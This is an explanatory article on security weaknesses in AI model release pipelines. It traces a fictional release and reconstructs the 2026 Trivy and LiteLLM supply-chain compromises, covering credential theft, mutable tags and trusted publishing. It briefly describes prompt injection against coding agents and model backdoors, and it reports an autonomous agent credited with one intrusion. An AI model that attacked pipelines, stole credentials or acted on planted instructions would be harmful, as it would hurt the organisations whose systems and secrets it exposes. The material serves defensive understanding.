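# Security weaknesses in AI release pipelines

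## How an AI release travels from training to users

An AI release pipeline is the sequence of steps for testing, packaging, approving, publishing and deploying a trained model and the software around it. Training produces a set of model files, stored by the company. Users download the model or access it as a service over the internet. Between training and use, many machines, accounts and people handle the files, and several of them can change what users receive.

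Attackers have exploited the path from development to users in ordinary software for years. In the SolarWinds compromise, discovered in 2020, they altered a network-management product while the company's build system was assembling it. The source code showed no trace of the change, and the malware reached 18,000 customers, according to Palo Alto Networks' *Top 10 CI/CD Security Risks* (2023). AI releases have the same faults that made such attacks possible, and a few of their own. Four weaknesses recur: steps share credentials, some steps run outside managed control, nobody verifies the model files, and temporary bypasses stay in place. Following a single release from start to finish shows where each one occurs.

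### One release, stage by stage

In this fictional example, a company called Aldine wants to release a language model called Tern 2. The model has 70 billion weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves. At two bytes each, the weights take up 140 gigabytes.

The release starts with a checkpoint, a snapshot of the weights that the training job writes to storage every few hours. The job runs under a service account, which is an identity for software instead of a person. Its credential (any password, key or token that lets its holder act on a system) allows it to read the training data and write to one storage area. A researcher picks the snapshot to release. The result is a directory containing the weights in about thirty large files, a configuration file, and a tokenizer, which cuts text into the units that the model processes. Engineers call each of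 these files an artifact, their term for anything the pipeline produces or consumes.

Aldine can now compute a digest of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. If someone alters one of the 70 billion weights, the digest of the file that holds it no longer matches the one on record. The comparison takes no special skill. Codecov, a company whose tool measures how much of a program its tests cover, learned this way that it had been compromised. According to Palo Alto Networks, a customer found that the digest of a script downloaded from Codecov differed from that of the copy on GitHub, a code-hosting site. By then the altered script had been stealing secrets from thousands of build pipelines.

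Next, an evaluation job loads the checkpoint on another machine and tests it. The job reads the weights with a token, a string of characters that software presents in place of a password. Aldine's evaluation token might only allow reading from the checkpoint storage and expire at midnight. Until then, anyone who copies the token has the same access.

The job produces a results file recording that Tern 2 scored 81 on a benchmark. An ordinary text file is weak evidence, because nothing ties the score to the bytes of a particular model and anyone with write access can edit it. An attestation fixes both problems. It is a signed statement about an artifact, such as a statement by Aldine's evaluation service that the model with digest 9f2c… scored 81 on that benchmark. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, calls this a property claim and distinguishes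 it from integrity claims (this model has this digest) and provenance claims (this process made this model from these inputs). All three include the identity of whoever makes the claim. In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) write that companies rarely bind training and release claims cryptographically to the artifacts concerned, which they describe as a core gap.

The signature on the statement is cryptographic proof that the holder of a key or identity vouched for a digest. Aldine's evaluation service signs with a private key, and a customer checks the signature with the matching public key. If someone changes the 81 to a 91, the check fails. The customer still has to decide whose signature to trust. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* introduces a command-line tool that requires the person verifying a model to supply the signer's expected identity and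 the service that vouches for it. Without that requirement, a valid signature from a stranger would pass.

Training files are awkward to serve from, so an Aldine engineer next converts them to another format and quantizes the model, which means storing each weight in fewer bits. At four bits per weight, Tern 2 shrinks to 35 gigabytes. She does this on her own workstation, with a personal credential that can read and overwrite nearly everything her team owns. The new files have new digests, but the evaluation attestation still refers to the old files, which Aldine will never deploy. Nobody can tell from the digests alone whether the new files are a faithful conversion. The Coalition for Secure AI therefore asks producers to sign every derived version afresh, including quantized ones, and to sign as early as possible, since an insider could tamper with a model between the end of training and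 publication.

The engineer uploads the converted files to a model registry, a versioned store inside the company, using a token with write access. (A model hub such as Hugging Face does the same job for the public.) The registry creates an entry, "tern-2, version 14", and she attaches the label "production". That label is a mutable reference, a name that can later point to different content. SLSA, an industry specification for protecting software against tampering on its way to users, describes package registries in a similar way, as a mapping from the mutable names that consumers request to the immutable artifacts they receive. Publishing updates that mapping. Whoever can move the label can therefore change what Aldine's servers load without touching any existing file. The defence is pinning, or naming a dependency by an exact version or, more strongly, by the digest of its content.

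Model weights need software to run them. Aldine needs a serving image, which is a container image that bundles the serving program with its libraries, and a client library that customers install to call the model. Aldine builds both with CI/CD (continuous integration and delivery), which automatically runs the pipeline's steps when code changes or someone requests a release. When an engineer merges a fix to the serving code, the CI/CD system starts a runner, the machine that executes a pipeline step. Aldine's runner is a virtual machine that exists for eleven minutes. It fetches the code, installs a couple of hundred outside packages, runs the tests and builds the image. To do this, it holds a token for the source repository, another for the image store, and perhaps a third for the public index from which Python programmers install packages.

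Outside code that runs during the build can also reach those tokens. Palo Alto Networks observes that adding a third-party service to a build usually takes one or two lines of configuration, and that the service then runs with full access to whatever that stage can reach. The 2026 compromises of LiteLLM, a library for calling many companies' models through one interface, showed that client libraries are as worthwhile a target for attackers as model weights.

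A careful build also produces provenance, a record of where, how and from what inputs an artifact was made. The record for the serving image might state that image b71e… was built by the workflow "release" on Aldine's build service from source revision 4d0a…. How far the record can be trusted depends on who could have forged it, and SLSA grades builds accordingly. At Build Level 1, the record may be unsigned and is trivial to forge. Level 2 requires a hosted build platform to generate and sign the record itself. Level 3 also prevents the build steps from accessing the signing key, so a malicious package running inside the build cannot sign a clean record for its own output.

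At the approval stage, a person is supposed to review all this. A release manager logs in with her company account, reads the test results and malware scans, and approves the release. This creates an approval record, which establishes little unless it lists the digests of the weights, the image and the library. The approval is a release gate, a check that must pass before an artifact moves to the next stage. Tan and colleagues propose automating much of this check. Their gate verifies signatures and attestations where they exist, refuses file formats that can run code, scans the packages, and then allows, quarantines or blocks the artifact. So far it is a design with a test plan, without measurements of how many attacks it stops or how much it slows a release.

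At publication, a runner copies the weights to a public hub, the image to an image store and the library to the package index. It needs a credential with permission to publish to each one. Other people's machines then fetch these releases by name, often automatically. Many of those people build further products, so one company's release can be the start of another's pipeline. Google (2025) divides the making of an AI application into at least three stages (training a large model, fine-tuning it for a task, and embedding it in an application) and notes that different teams, sometimes at different companies, usually handle each stage and pass models along through hubs.

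In the last step, a server loads the model by starting the serving image, reading the weights with its own credential and placing them in memory. The running process then answers users. The Coalition for Secure AI wants consumers to verify the signature straight after download and ideally again just before the weights are loaded from disk into memory. The second check matters because most model formats in use in 2024 could run code automatically when loaded, according to *From MLOps to MLOops* (2024), the security company JFrog's study of six open-source platforms for building and deploying models. A tampered file in such a format can run malicious code with whatever access the server has.

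### What differs from ordinary software

An AI release mostly follows the same path as other software, but the weights differ in several ways, including their size. Computing a digest for 140 gigabytes of weights takes minutes, compared with a fraction of a second for a typical software package, so operators may be tempted to skip the check when a server has to start quickly. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends a signed list with one digest per file, so that machines can compute digests in parallel and users can verify only the files they load.

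Nobody can review weights by reading them. A programmer can show a colleague the ten lines of code they changed, but a change to the weights is a few billion slightly different numbers. Google points out that tampering can range from a slight alteration of the weights to new behaviour that appears only on specific inputs, and a test suite that lacks those inputs will pass the altered model. The practical substitute for reading is to establish that the files came from a known process, so digests and provenance matter far more than they do in ordinary software.

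The serving code and weights in a release are also updated on different schedules, so the versions running together may never have been tested together. JFrog contrasts a conventional pipeline, which might build every night from changes to the source code, with a model pipeline that might train every night from changes to the dataset, evaluate the result and deploy it if it passes. In the second case no one has proposed a code change, so there is no code review.

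Servers often fetch weights at start-up from storage outside the container image, so the image's digest and signature do not cover the weights.

Access is also hard to control because data scientists, machine-learning engineers, privacy staff and compliance officers all need some of it, usually in separate tools with separate permissions. Cloud Security Alliance's *The Hidden Security Threats Lurking in Your Machine Learning Pipeline* (2025) gives the example of a user who has limited rights in the system that stores data versions but can manipulate deployments through strong rights in the CI/CD platform. In three of the platforms that JFrog examined, the default configuration let anyone who could reach the platform over the network run code on it.

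### The four weaknesses on the path

Shared credentials are passwords, keys or tokens that several steps, tools or people use, or that let one step do another step's work. If the runner that tests Aldine's client library also holds the token used to publish it, a malicious test dependency can publish a release. The blast radius is everything an attacker can read or change after compromising one step or credential.

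An unmanaged step is one that affects a release but that the pipeline does not define, fix in content, review and log. An example is the conversion of Tern 2 on a workstation. There is no record of which script version ran or what else was on that machine.

Handovers are a weak point in the release when model files go unverified. Aldine approves one set of files, but its servers load whatever files the label "production" points to. Unless an automated check compares the digests of the approved files with those of the loaded files, the servers can run files that Aldine never approved.

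A bypass is a permitted or improvised way around a release gate, usually meant to be temporary. For example, the malware scanner might fail on Tern 2's new file format the night before launch, so an administrator switches it off for that repository. If the launch goes well and nobody switches the scanner back on, Tern 3 also ships unscanned.

None of these four weaknesses is specific to AI. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of security faults, released its Top 10 CI/CD Security Risks in 2022. The list draws on hundreds of CI/CD environments, discussions with practitioners and published incidents. It gives no figures for how often each fault occurs, so it is more useful as a shared vocabulary than as a ranking. The table shows the four weaknesses beside their closest counterparts in the OWASP list.

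| Weakness | Main places on Tern 2's path | Closest entries in the list |
|---|---|---|
| Shared credentials | Conversion, building, publication | CICD-SEC-6 Insufficient Credential Hygiene; CICD-SEC-2 Inadequate Identity and Access Management; CICD-SEC-5 Insufficient PBAC (pipeline-based access controls) |
| Unmanaged steps | Conversion; outside tools in the build | CICD-SEC-8 Ungoverned Usage of 3rd Party Services; CICD-SEC-10 Insufficient Logging and Visibility |
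| Unverified model files | Registry, publication, loading | CICD-SEC-9 Improper Artifact Integrity Validation |
| Bypasses that stay in place | Approval, and any other gate | CICD-SEC-1 Insufficient Flow Control Mechanisms |

The fit is close for credentials. Palo Alto Networks' 2023 edition, which explains each entry, advises against using one set of credentials in several contexts and recommends giving each step only the secrets it requires. The fit is looser for unmanaged steps. The entry on third-party services covers outside tools that nobody vetted, but no single entry fully covers an employee's own laptop. For bypasses, the flow-control entry describes attackers who exploit users or branches that a company has exempted from its protection rules, and it recommends avoiding such exemptions where possible. It does not suggest giving them an end date, although the entry on identities recommends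 one for outside collaborators' permissions. The remaining three entries (dependency chain abuse, poisoned pipeline execution and insecure system configuration) mostly concern how an attacker first gets into a pipeline.

### Where the subject stops

Theft of the weights is one of two well-known threats to AI models that lie mostly outside the release pipeline. An attacker can approximate a model by sending it many queries and working backwards from the answers. This method, which the Cloud Security Alliance calls extraction, involves no release step. Theft becomes a release problem when a pipeline credential gives access to the stored weights. The engineer who converted Tern 2 held a credential that could read every weight file her team owned, and a thief who copied it could take the weights without sending any queries. IBM's *Abusing MLOps platforms to compromise ML models and enterprise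 data lakes* includes the confidentiality of models, along with their integrity and availability, among the things at stake when an intruder gets into the platforms that manage them.

The other is poisoned training data, meaning examples that an attacker plants before the first checkpoint exists so that the model learns a hidden fault. A poisoned model can pass every digest, signature and provenance check because its files are exactly the ones its maker produced. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that integrity checks alone cannot rule out such a backdoor, and Google's claim that signing protects users assumes that the training infrastructure is trustworthy. Poisoning becomes a release pipeline weakness when a release step lets it through. For example, a pipeline might retrain nightly on whatever the dataset contains and deploy any model with a passing score, without anyone approving that version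 of the data.

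## Shared and long-lived credentials

A credential works for whoever holds it. A package index can verify that Aldine's publishing token is genuine, but not whether it came from Aldine's release job or a thief's script. The damage a thief can do depends on how many pipeline steps can read the credential, how much it lets its holder change, and how long it stays valid.

Two credentials from the release of Tern 2 differ in access and lifespan. The evaluation job's token is read-only and expires at midnight. The engineer who converted the weights has a personal credential that never expires and can overwrite her team's files. Any program on her workstation could read that credential.

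### Counting the blast radius

Suppose Aldine's CI/CD system takes the client library through unit tests of individual functions, integration tests of how the parts work together, security scans, and publishing. The publishing stage needs a token for PyPI (the Python Package Index), a token for GitHub's container registry, and a password for Docker Hub, another image store. If the stages share one environment, all four can read all three secrets, which makes 12 stage-secret pairs. If each stage runs in isolation with only the secrets it needs, only the publishing stage's 3 pairs remain.

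| Stage | Publishing secrets within reach, shared environment | Publishing secrets within reach, isolated stages |
|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | 3 | 0 |
| Integration tests | 3 | 0 |
| Security scans | 3 | 0 |
| Publishing | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 12 | 3 |

Aldine had no use for the nine pairs that disappear, and each one was a route by which a compromised test tool or scanner could lead to a forged release. Sharing also becomes riskier as a pipeline grows, because a fifth stage, such as a licence check, adds three pairs to the shared environment and none to the isolated one.

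The count doesn't reflect a credential's scope or lifetime. A token that can upload one package counts the same as a token for every package in the account, and a token that expires in minutes counts the same as a password unchanged for three years. Isolation also leaves the last three pairs in place. Aldine could split publishing into three jobs, one per destination. The total would still be three, but an intruder in the Docker Hub job could no longer publish to PyPI. Trusted publishing addresses credential lifetime by replacing the stored key with a short-lived token for a named workflow.

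The four stages and three destinations come from a real pipeline. LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), listed them in *Security Townhall Updates* when they explained how an attacker had published two malicious versions of the library. Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* reports that the pipeline's security-scan job could reach over 230 secrets, including cloud keys, production database addresses and keys for dozens of AI providers. Some of these entries are settings, such as a number of worker processes, so the true figure is somewhat lower. Even 200 secrets shared across four stages would make 800 pairs of stage and secret.

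### From Trivy to LiteLLM

The March 2026 attack began with a different product, Trivy, an open-source scanner from Aqua Security. Developers run it in their pipelines to find known vulnerabilities in code and container images. Trend Micro points out that scanners need broad read access, including to configuration files, the runner's memory and environment variables (named values that the system hands to the programs in a job). Pipelines often pass secrets to jobs in those variables, so a compromised scanner can collect the secrets without breaking into anything else.

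Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) dates the first intrusion to late February, when attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's use of GitHub Actions, GitHub's CI/CD service, and extracted a privileged access token. According to SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026), the misconfigured workflows used a trigger that lets an outsider's proposed code change start a job with the repository's own privileges. SOCRadar attributes the intrusion to an autonomous agent called hackerbot-claw. It says TeamPCP, the criminal group behind the later stages, only used the access that survived, whereas Pluto Security's *Analyzing the Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM* attributes the February intrusion to TeamPCP as well.

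Aqua disclosed the intrusion on March 1 and rotated its credentials, issuing new ones and cancelling the old, but it did not cancel all the old ones at the same moment. According to the official vulnerability record, reproduced in NixOS's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain briefly compromised* (2026), an attacker with one working token could have read the new secrets as they were issued over the few days of the rotation. For example, if tokens A and B can both read a company's secret store, and the company replaces A on Monday and B on Wednesday, an attacker who holds B can read the new A on Tuesday and still have access after B is cancelled.

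It is unclear whether it happened this way at Aqua. Boost Security's *20 Days Later* (2026) considered it highly likely that the attacker reused the token from February, which Aqua might never have rotated. CloudSEK's *TeamPCP Campaign Timeline* likewise gives a period of about 20 days in which an automation token stayed usable, but presents the figure as its own reconstruction. Aqua says only that the rotation was not fully comprehensive and left some credentials valid.

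On March 19, at about 17:43 UTC, the attacker used that access. Many pipelines run Trivy through a component called trivy-action, which they reference by a version tag that can be changed to point to different code. The attacker pointed 76 of trivy-action's 77 tags to malicious code, along with all seven tags of a companion component. The attacker also used a service account called aqua-bot to make Trivy's release automation publish a malicious version of the scanner, 0.69.4. The malicious code in trivy-action collected secrets before running the real scan, so users saw the results they expected.

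Aqua reports that it identified and contained the attack within about three hours. GitHub's advisory, *GHSA-69FQ-XP46-6X23* (2026), gives about three hours of exposure for the scanner but about twelve for trivy-action. The attacker remained active after that. On March 22 someone published two more malicious Trivy images and made internal Aqua repositories public. CloudSEK links activity that day to a second service account, which nobody had considered compromised and which touched 43 repositories in another organisation. Pluto Security reports that on March 23 TeamPCP hijacked all 35 version tags of a scanning component from Checkmarx, another security company.

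LiteLLM's pipeline also ran Trivy. At 10:39 UTC on March 24 the attacker published LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI, followed 13 minutes later by 1.82.8. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) concludes from the initial evidence that the attacker bypassed the official pipeline and uploaded both versions directly. A direct upload required only a token that PyPI accepted. The source code on GitHub contained no malicious change, so a reviewer watching the repository would not have seen the attack.

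Both versions searched the machine for cloud keys, SSH keys (which open remote logins), database passwords and environment variables, and sent what they found to the attacker. In 1.82.7 this happened only when a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy component. Version 1.82.8 added a file that Python processes whenever it starts, so having the package installed was enough. According to SOCRadar, a bug made the malware spawn processes until machines ran out of memory, and engineers discovered it when they traced the crashes to LiteLLM.

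The attacker had GitHub access as well as a PyPI token. A researcher posted a public warning on LiteLLM's GitHub page at 11:48 UTC, and an hour later the attacker closed it from Dholakia's account. Between 12:58 and 13:02 the attacker used the same account to make 70 of the company's private repositories public, several of which contained customers' production configurations. The attacker also overwrote the front pages of 182 of Dholakia's personal repositories. Boost Security infers from this that the attacker had his personal GitHub token, because administrative rights over the company's repositories would not have given access to his own.

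Dholakia and Jaff identified three factors that contributed to the LiteLLM compromise. All steps shared one environment on CircleCI, their CI/CD service, so a compromised component could reach credentials intended for other steps. The publishing credentials were static secrets stored in that environment, with no early expiry. The pipeline also did not pin the Trivy scanner to a known version, so it could run a malicious one. On this account, isolated stages would have kept the scanner away from the PyPI token. A short-lived token might also have expired before anyone could use it, because up to five days passed between the malicious Trivy release and the malicious LiteLLM packages.

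### How the token was taken

Boost Security checked the pipeline's logs and found no evidence that LiteLLM's scan job had installed a malicious copy of Trivy. The job installed Trivy from Aqua's Linux package repository, which supplied a clean version, 0.69.3, in every run that Boost Security sampled between March 19 and 24. LiteLLM's GitHub workflows did not use trivy-action, so the moved tags could not have affected them. If the token did leak through Trivy, the most likely remaining routes are a malicious copy downloaded from Trivy's GitHub release page or a malicious container image. Either could have run in another job or on a developer's computer.

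A job outside the sampled runs could still have used the malicious version, and LiteLLM had records that Boost Security lacked and help from Google's incident-response firm Mandiant. But Dholakia and Jaff described the scan-job theory only as their current understanding and published no log showing the malicious version. A LiteLLM maintainer had earlier pointed to Trivy, but that comment linked to public research based partly on Boost Security's own work, so it was hardly independent confirmation. In August, SOCRadar still wrote that the compromised scanner had entered the build through the system package manager, although the logs for that channel show a clean version.

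Which fix would have worked depends on where the token leaked. If it leaked from the scan job, isolating the stages would have stopped the attack. If it leaked from a developer's laptop, only a shorter token lifetime or narrower permissions could have helped. The shared environment was a serious weakness in either case, but nobody has shown that it was the cause.

### How long, and how many victims

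LiteLLM states that the malicious packages were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours 32 minutes, with 1 hour 19 minutes from upload to the first report and another 1 hour 12 minutes until PyPI quarantined the project. Pluto Security estimates about three hours.

PyPI's figure of 152 minutes is more credible than 40 minutes, because PyPI received the reports and imposed the quarantine. A quarantine 40 minutes after 10:39 would have come at 11:19, half an hour before the public warning on GitHub. The download counts also support the longer figure. PyPI counted over 119,000 downloads of the two versions during the attack and puts LiteLLM's normal rate at about 1,700 installs a minute. At that rate, all versions together would have had about 68,000 installs in 40 minutes and about 258,000 in 152 minutes. The 119,000 downloads are 46% of the larger total,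 which fits PyPI's estimate that 40 to 50% of installs were unpinned and took the newest version.

Other windows are longer because they measure something else. LiteLLM advised anyone who had installed the package before 16:00 UTC to check their systems, and eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (2026) mentions that Google used a window of more than six hours when it investigated its own agent-building kit.

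Estimates of the number of victims vary far more. Comparitech's *LiteLLM supply chain attack compromises thousands* (2026) estimates that around 500,000 credentials were stolen. Mandiant, as cited in Dream's *How a Security Scanner Took Down the AI Supply Chain*, had counted over 1,000 affected business-software environments by March 24. In August, researchers obtained what appeared to be the stolen data. Hudson Rock's *Largest AI Supply Chain Breach of 2026* (2026) describes a 153-gigabyte archive of 433,909 files, including 118,829 dumps from CI/CD runners that its analysts matched to 2,488 company domains. CloudSEK announced over 2,500 organisations and 434,000 pipelines. The second figure probably counts files rather than separate pipelines, since it nearly matches Hudson Rock's file count and SOCRadar uses it for files. eSecurity Planet also reports a claim that 195 terabytes were stolen,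 more than a thousand times the size of the archive.

None of these figures counts confirmed victims. SecurityWeek's *Over 2,500 Organizations Impacted by LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* quotes CloudSEK's warning that its figures describe reconstructed exposure and do not prove that every listed organisation was compromised. The Hacker News (2026) explains that a high-confidence match in CloudSEK's data identifies whose systems a file came from, mainly from machine names and the email domains of people who committed code. Individual rows can be badly misleading. In the records SOCRadar examined, one organisation appears with 3,459 secrets from six files, while Volkswagen appears with 2,242 pipeline runs and no secrets. The count also omits some victims. GitGuardian's *Inside the LiteLLM Hack* (2026) notes that many dumps contain no email address, domain or machine name, so nobody can warn their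 owners.

SOCRadar found that 2,085 of the 2,188 organisations in its set (95%) had files in the collection from before March 24, when no malicious LiteLLM package yet existed. The earliest file dates from 18:05 UTC on March 19, 22 minutes after the attacker moved the Trivy tags. Most of the "LiteLLM victims" in the August headlines therefore probably lost their secrets through the compromised Trivy scanner.

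SOCRadar reports that CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, assessed with high confidence that attackers got into a European Commission cloud account through the Trivy stage and took about 92 gigabytes of compressed data. Among the organisations in SOCRadar's set, 321 had exposed Amazon cloud keys, 157 OpenAI keys and 55 Docker tokens. CybelAngel's *The LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* reports large numbers of Amazon keys in plain text in runners' environment variables. LiteLLM had stored its own publishing secrets the same way. Attackers can use a stolen Docker token to start the same cycle at another company. PyPI describes a second package, Telnyx, that attackers compromised in the same campaign.

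### How often AI credentials leak

Keys can leak without an attack when a developer publishes them by mistake. GitGuardian, which sells tools for detecting secrets, searches new public commits (saved sets of changes) on GitHub for strings that look like credentials. Its report *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counts 28.65 million new ones in 2025, 34% more than the year before. Public commits grew by 43% over the same period, so the rate per commit fell slightly. Credentials for AI services grew faster than commits, rising by 81% to 1,275,105, or about 4% of the total.

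Leaks grew fastest among credentials for the tools around the models. Credentials for orchestration, retrieval and vector storage leaked five times faster than those for the main model providers, and leaks of keys for OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, grew 48-fold, according to SC Media. GitGuardian also searched configuration files for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to tools and data, and found 24,008 different secrets, of which it confirmed that 2,117 (8.8%) worked. This gap is a reason for caution with the larger totals, because a string that resembles a key may be expired, fake or impossible to check automatically. The MCP leaks occur partly because popular setup guides often tell users to paste the key straight into the file.

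Secrets appeared in 3.2% of commits made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. GitGuardian warns against blaming the tool alone, because developers decide what to accept and publish. The comparison also does not adjust for the possibility that people who use coding agents build more projects that need keys.

For its 2025 *Exposure Report*, the security company Wiz started with the 50 private companies in the Forbes AI 50 instead of a stream of commits, and set aside the few with no presence on GitHub. Its researchers searched the full history of each repository, deleted copies, workflow logs, and the personal repositories of employees and contributors, all places that ordinary scanners seldom check. They found verified secrets for 65% of the companies. One of the companies with leaked secrets had no public repositories and only 14 members on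 GitHub. Another company had 60 public repositories and no leak that Wiz could find, so having many public repositories does not make leaks inevitable.

The sample is small and consists of prominent start-ups, so the 65% figure is not a reliable estimate for AI companies in general. The individual cases are more informative about release pipelines. In a deleted copy of one company's repository, Wiz found a Hugging Face token that gave access to about 1,000 private models. Keys for a service that tracks training runs exposed the training data of many private models at the same company. When Wiz tried to report its findings, almost half of its messages never arrived or got no reply.

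GitGuardian estimates that internal repositories are about six times as likely as public ones to contain secrets. About 28% of incidents begin outside repositories, in tools such as Slack and Jira, where people paste a password to fix something urgent. GitGuardian also analyzed data that a software worm called Shai-Hulud stole from 6,943 machines, 59% of which were CI/CD runners. The machines held 33,185 different secrets in 294,842 places, so each secret appeared about nine times on average.

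### Service accounts, model platforms and agents

Companies often give a service account wide permissions so that it can automate work in many repositories. An intruder who takes over the account gets the same permissions, so a compromise in one project can spread to all the others the account serves. Aqua reports that the attacker also tried to steal more credentials by using aqua-bot to plant malicious workflows in three repositories. GitGuardian suggests that companies start by establishing which non-human identities exist, who owns each one and what it can access. CloudSEK's description of the second compromised service account at Aqua suggests that an incident team can easily miss one.

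On machine-learning platforms, the same credential often gives access to both models and data. IBM researchers demonstrated this on three platforms using stolen credentials. On Microsoft's Azure Machine Learning, they tricked a data scientist into granting them an access token and could then copy any model that person could access. On BigML, a single key of the kind that developers leave in public code was enough to download private datasets. On Google's Vertex AI, they took tokens from an engineer's workstation and exported the models she could access. These demonstrations were staged and required no flaw in the platforms, which correctly accepted valid credentials.

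An AI gateway such as LiteLLM holds many credentials because it calls many providers on a company's behalf and needs a key for each. SiliconANGLE (2026) quoted a report in which a researcher at the security company Forcepoint said that one compromised gateway gives an attacker access to OpenAI, Anthropic and Azure credentials at once. Gateways can also leak keys without an attacker. A LiteLLM incident report from March 18, six days before the malicious packages, describes a bug that could write users' API keys in plain text into logs (Jensen, Dholakia and colleagues, 2026). Anyone with access to those logs could read keys meant only for the gateway.

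AI agents are a new kind of credential holder. A coding agent that edits files, runs tests and proposes changes usually needs a token for the repository, and it often runs on a developer's machine, where it can also read the developer's other secrets. GitGuardian argues that the laptop becomes a better target as agents gain access to terminals, environment variables and credential stores. An attacker can attack it through a malicious package or prompt injection, which means planting text that the agent follows as an instruction.

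A repository token can indirectly let its holder publish releases. Suppose Aldine lets an agent merge changes to the client library, and every merge starts a release. The agent holds none of the three publishing secrets, so it would score zero in the table above, yet it can ship new code to every customer. A credential's blast radius includes everything its holder can trigger. To reduce it, Aldine would have to require a person's approval between merge and release.

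Agents also bring in software that nobody chose. According to HackerNoon's *I Spent 48 Hours Responding to the LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack*, the researcher who discovered the malicious LiteLLM release had never deliberately installed the library; his AI code editor had fetched it through an MCP plugin. Okta, which sells products for this, recommends in *LiteLLM supply chain attack* that companies assign each agent a human owner and replace its static keys with short-lived tokens. A company can tie these tokens to a private key on the agent's machine so that a copied token fails elsewhere. This works against a thief who copies a token to use on another machine, but less well against an attacker who controls the agent and can use the token from the agent's own machine.

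### Deleting a secret does not revoke it

A key exposed in a public file keeps working until its issuer, such as PyPI or a cloud provider, revokes it. Developers who notice the key naturally tend to delete the file, but that removes only one copy.

Deleting a key from a repository does not reliably hide it. Git, the system that stores the code, keeps earlier versions of every file, so anyone can open the version from before the deletion. Other people may also have copied the repository, and Wiz found working secrets in copies that their owners had deleted. After the attacker made LiteLLM's private repositories public, Boost Security found one that contained a private key for creating software licences. Making the repository private again would not remove copies that strangers might have taken, so Boost Security advised treating the key as compromised.

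PyPI's quarantine stopped new installations of the malicious LiteLLM versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, but every secret the malware had already sent out remained valid until its owner revoked it. SOCRadar later saw a broker on Telegram offering to sell over 150 gigabytes of data from the campaign.

Many owners never revoke leaked secrets. GitGuardian retested the leaked secrets that it had confirmed as valid in 2022 and found that nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and just above 64% a year later. Among valid secrets found in 2025, the share that still worked was not much higher, at 77% (GitGuardian, 2026). This suggests that an owner who does not revoke a secret soon after it leaks will probably leave it in place for years. LiteLLM had this problem again in its separate compromise of October 2026, which GitGuardian traces to an administrative key in a public repository. Someone had deleted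 the file, but the key stayed valid for more than four months.

GitGuardian's explanation is that teams fear causing an outage. Sharing credentials makes that fear reasonable. If only Aldine's publishing job uses a token, an engineer can revoke it, issue another and at worst delay one release. If ten jobs and two laptops use it, she has to find and update all twelve, and any she misses will stop working.

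## Replacing stored secrets with short-lived credentials

If Aldine's publishing job stored no token, a malicious scanner could not steal one and an engineer would not have to revoke it. Trusted publishing comes close to this by replacing the stored token with an upload token that expires within minutes. The package index issues this token after verifying which workflow the job belongs to. PyPI has offered the method since 2023, and npm, the main index of JavaScript packages, has since added its own version.

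### The token exchange

Aldine's engineer sets this up once, by registering a trusted publisher for the client library on PyPI's website. She enters the repository (aldine/tern-client), the workflow file (release.yml) and a GitHub environment called "release". An environment is a named set of rules that a job must satisfy before it starts.

Each release then follows the same steps, which Trail of Bits' *Trusted publishing* (2023) and PyPI's *Internals and Technical Details* describe:

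1. The workflow builds the package as usual.
2. The publishing job asks GitHub for an identity token. This is a signed statement in a standard format, OpenID Connect (OIDC), that lists facts about the running job. The facts are called claims.
3. The job sends the identity token to PyPI.
4. PyPI verifies GitHub's signature and compares the claims with the trusted publishers that projects have registered.
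5. If they match, PyPI issues an upload token for the matching projects.
6. The job uploads the package. The upload token stops working 15 minutes after PyPI issued it.

PyPI issues its own token, although it could have accepted the identity token directly. One reason is that PyPI's tokens begin with a recognisable prefix, so GitHub can spot them in public repositories and PyPI can revoke them automatically.

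| What PyPI checks | What it compares it with | What the check stops |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | The identity provider's key | A token that an attacker wrote |
| Repository | aldine/tern-client | A genuine token from the attacker's own repository |
| Owner's permanent ID number | The number PyPI stored at registration | Someone who takes over Aldine's abandoned username and recreates the repository |
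| Workflow file | release.yml | A token requested by another workflow, such as the tests |
| Environment, if registered | "release" | A job that skipped the environment's rules |
| Expiry time | The current time | A token copied from an old log |

Some of these checks are weaker than they look. The workflow check compares file names, so another workflow renamed to release.yml would pass. On GitLab, the claims identify only the top-level pipeline, and any job in it can request a valid token, according to PyPI's *Security model and considerations*. In the Open Source Security Foundation's guidance for package registries, Larson warns against relying only on the generic fields that every provider supplies, because for many providers they don't identify the publisher well enough. Implementations can also have bugs. Alpha-Omega, which funds open-source security work, describes an audit that found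 a short period in which PyPI still accepted an identity token but no longer blocked its reuse.

Short-lived credentials help mainly by giving thieves less time, since someone who steals a 15-minute token has to use it almost at once. That helps against some thefts more than others. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda surveyed 18 compromises of open-source projects from 2024 and 2025. As the software developer Willison summarizes the survey, about five began with stolen long-lived credentials, five with phishing, four with workflows that outsiders could trigger, three with a maintainer who handed control to the wrong person, and one with an expired domain. Trusted publishing removes the stored publishing token that attackers in the first group would look for. It protects much less against phishing, because someone who takes over a maintainer's account can change the project's publishing settings.

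### Malicious code inside the authorised job

In about six minutes on May 11, 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of open-source JavaScript libraries. NVD's *CVE-2026-45321 Detail*, the US government's record of the incident, confirms that npm accepted them through TanStack's legitimate trusted publisher and that nobody had modified the publishing workflow. The identity token named the correct repository and workflow.

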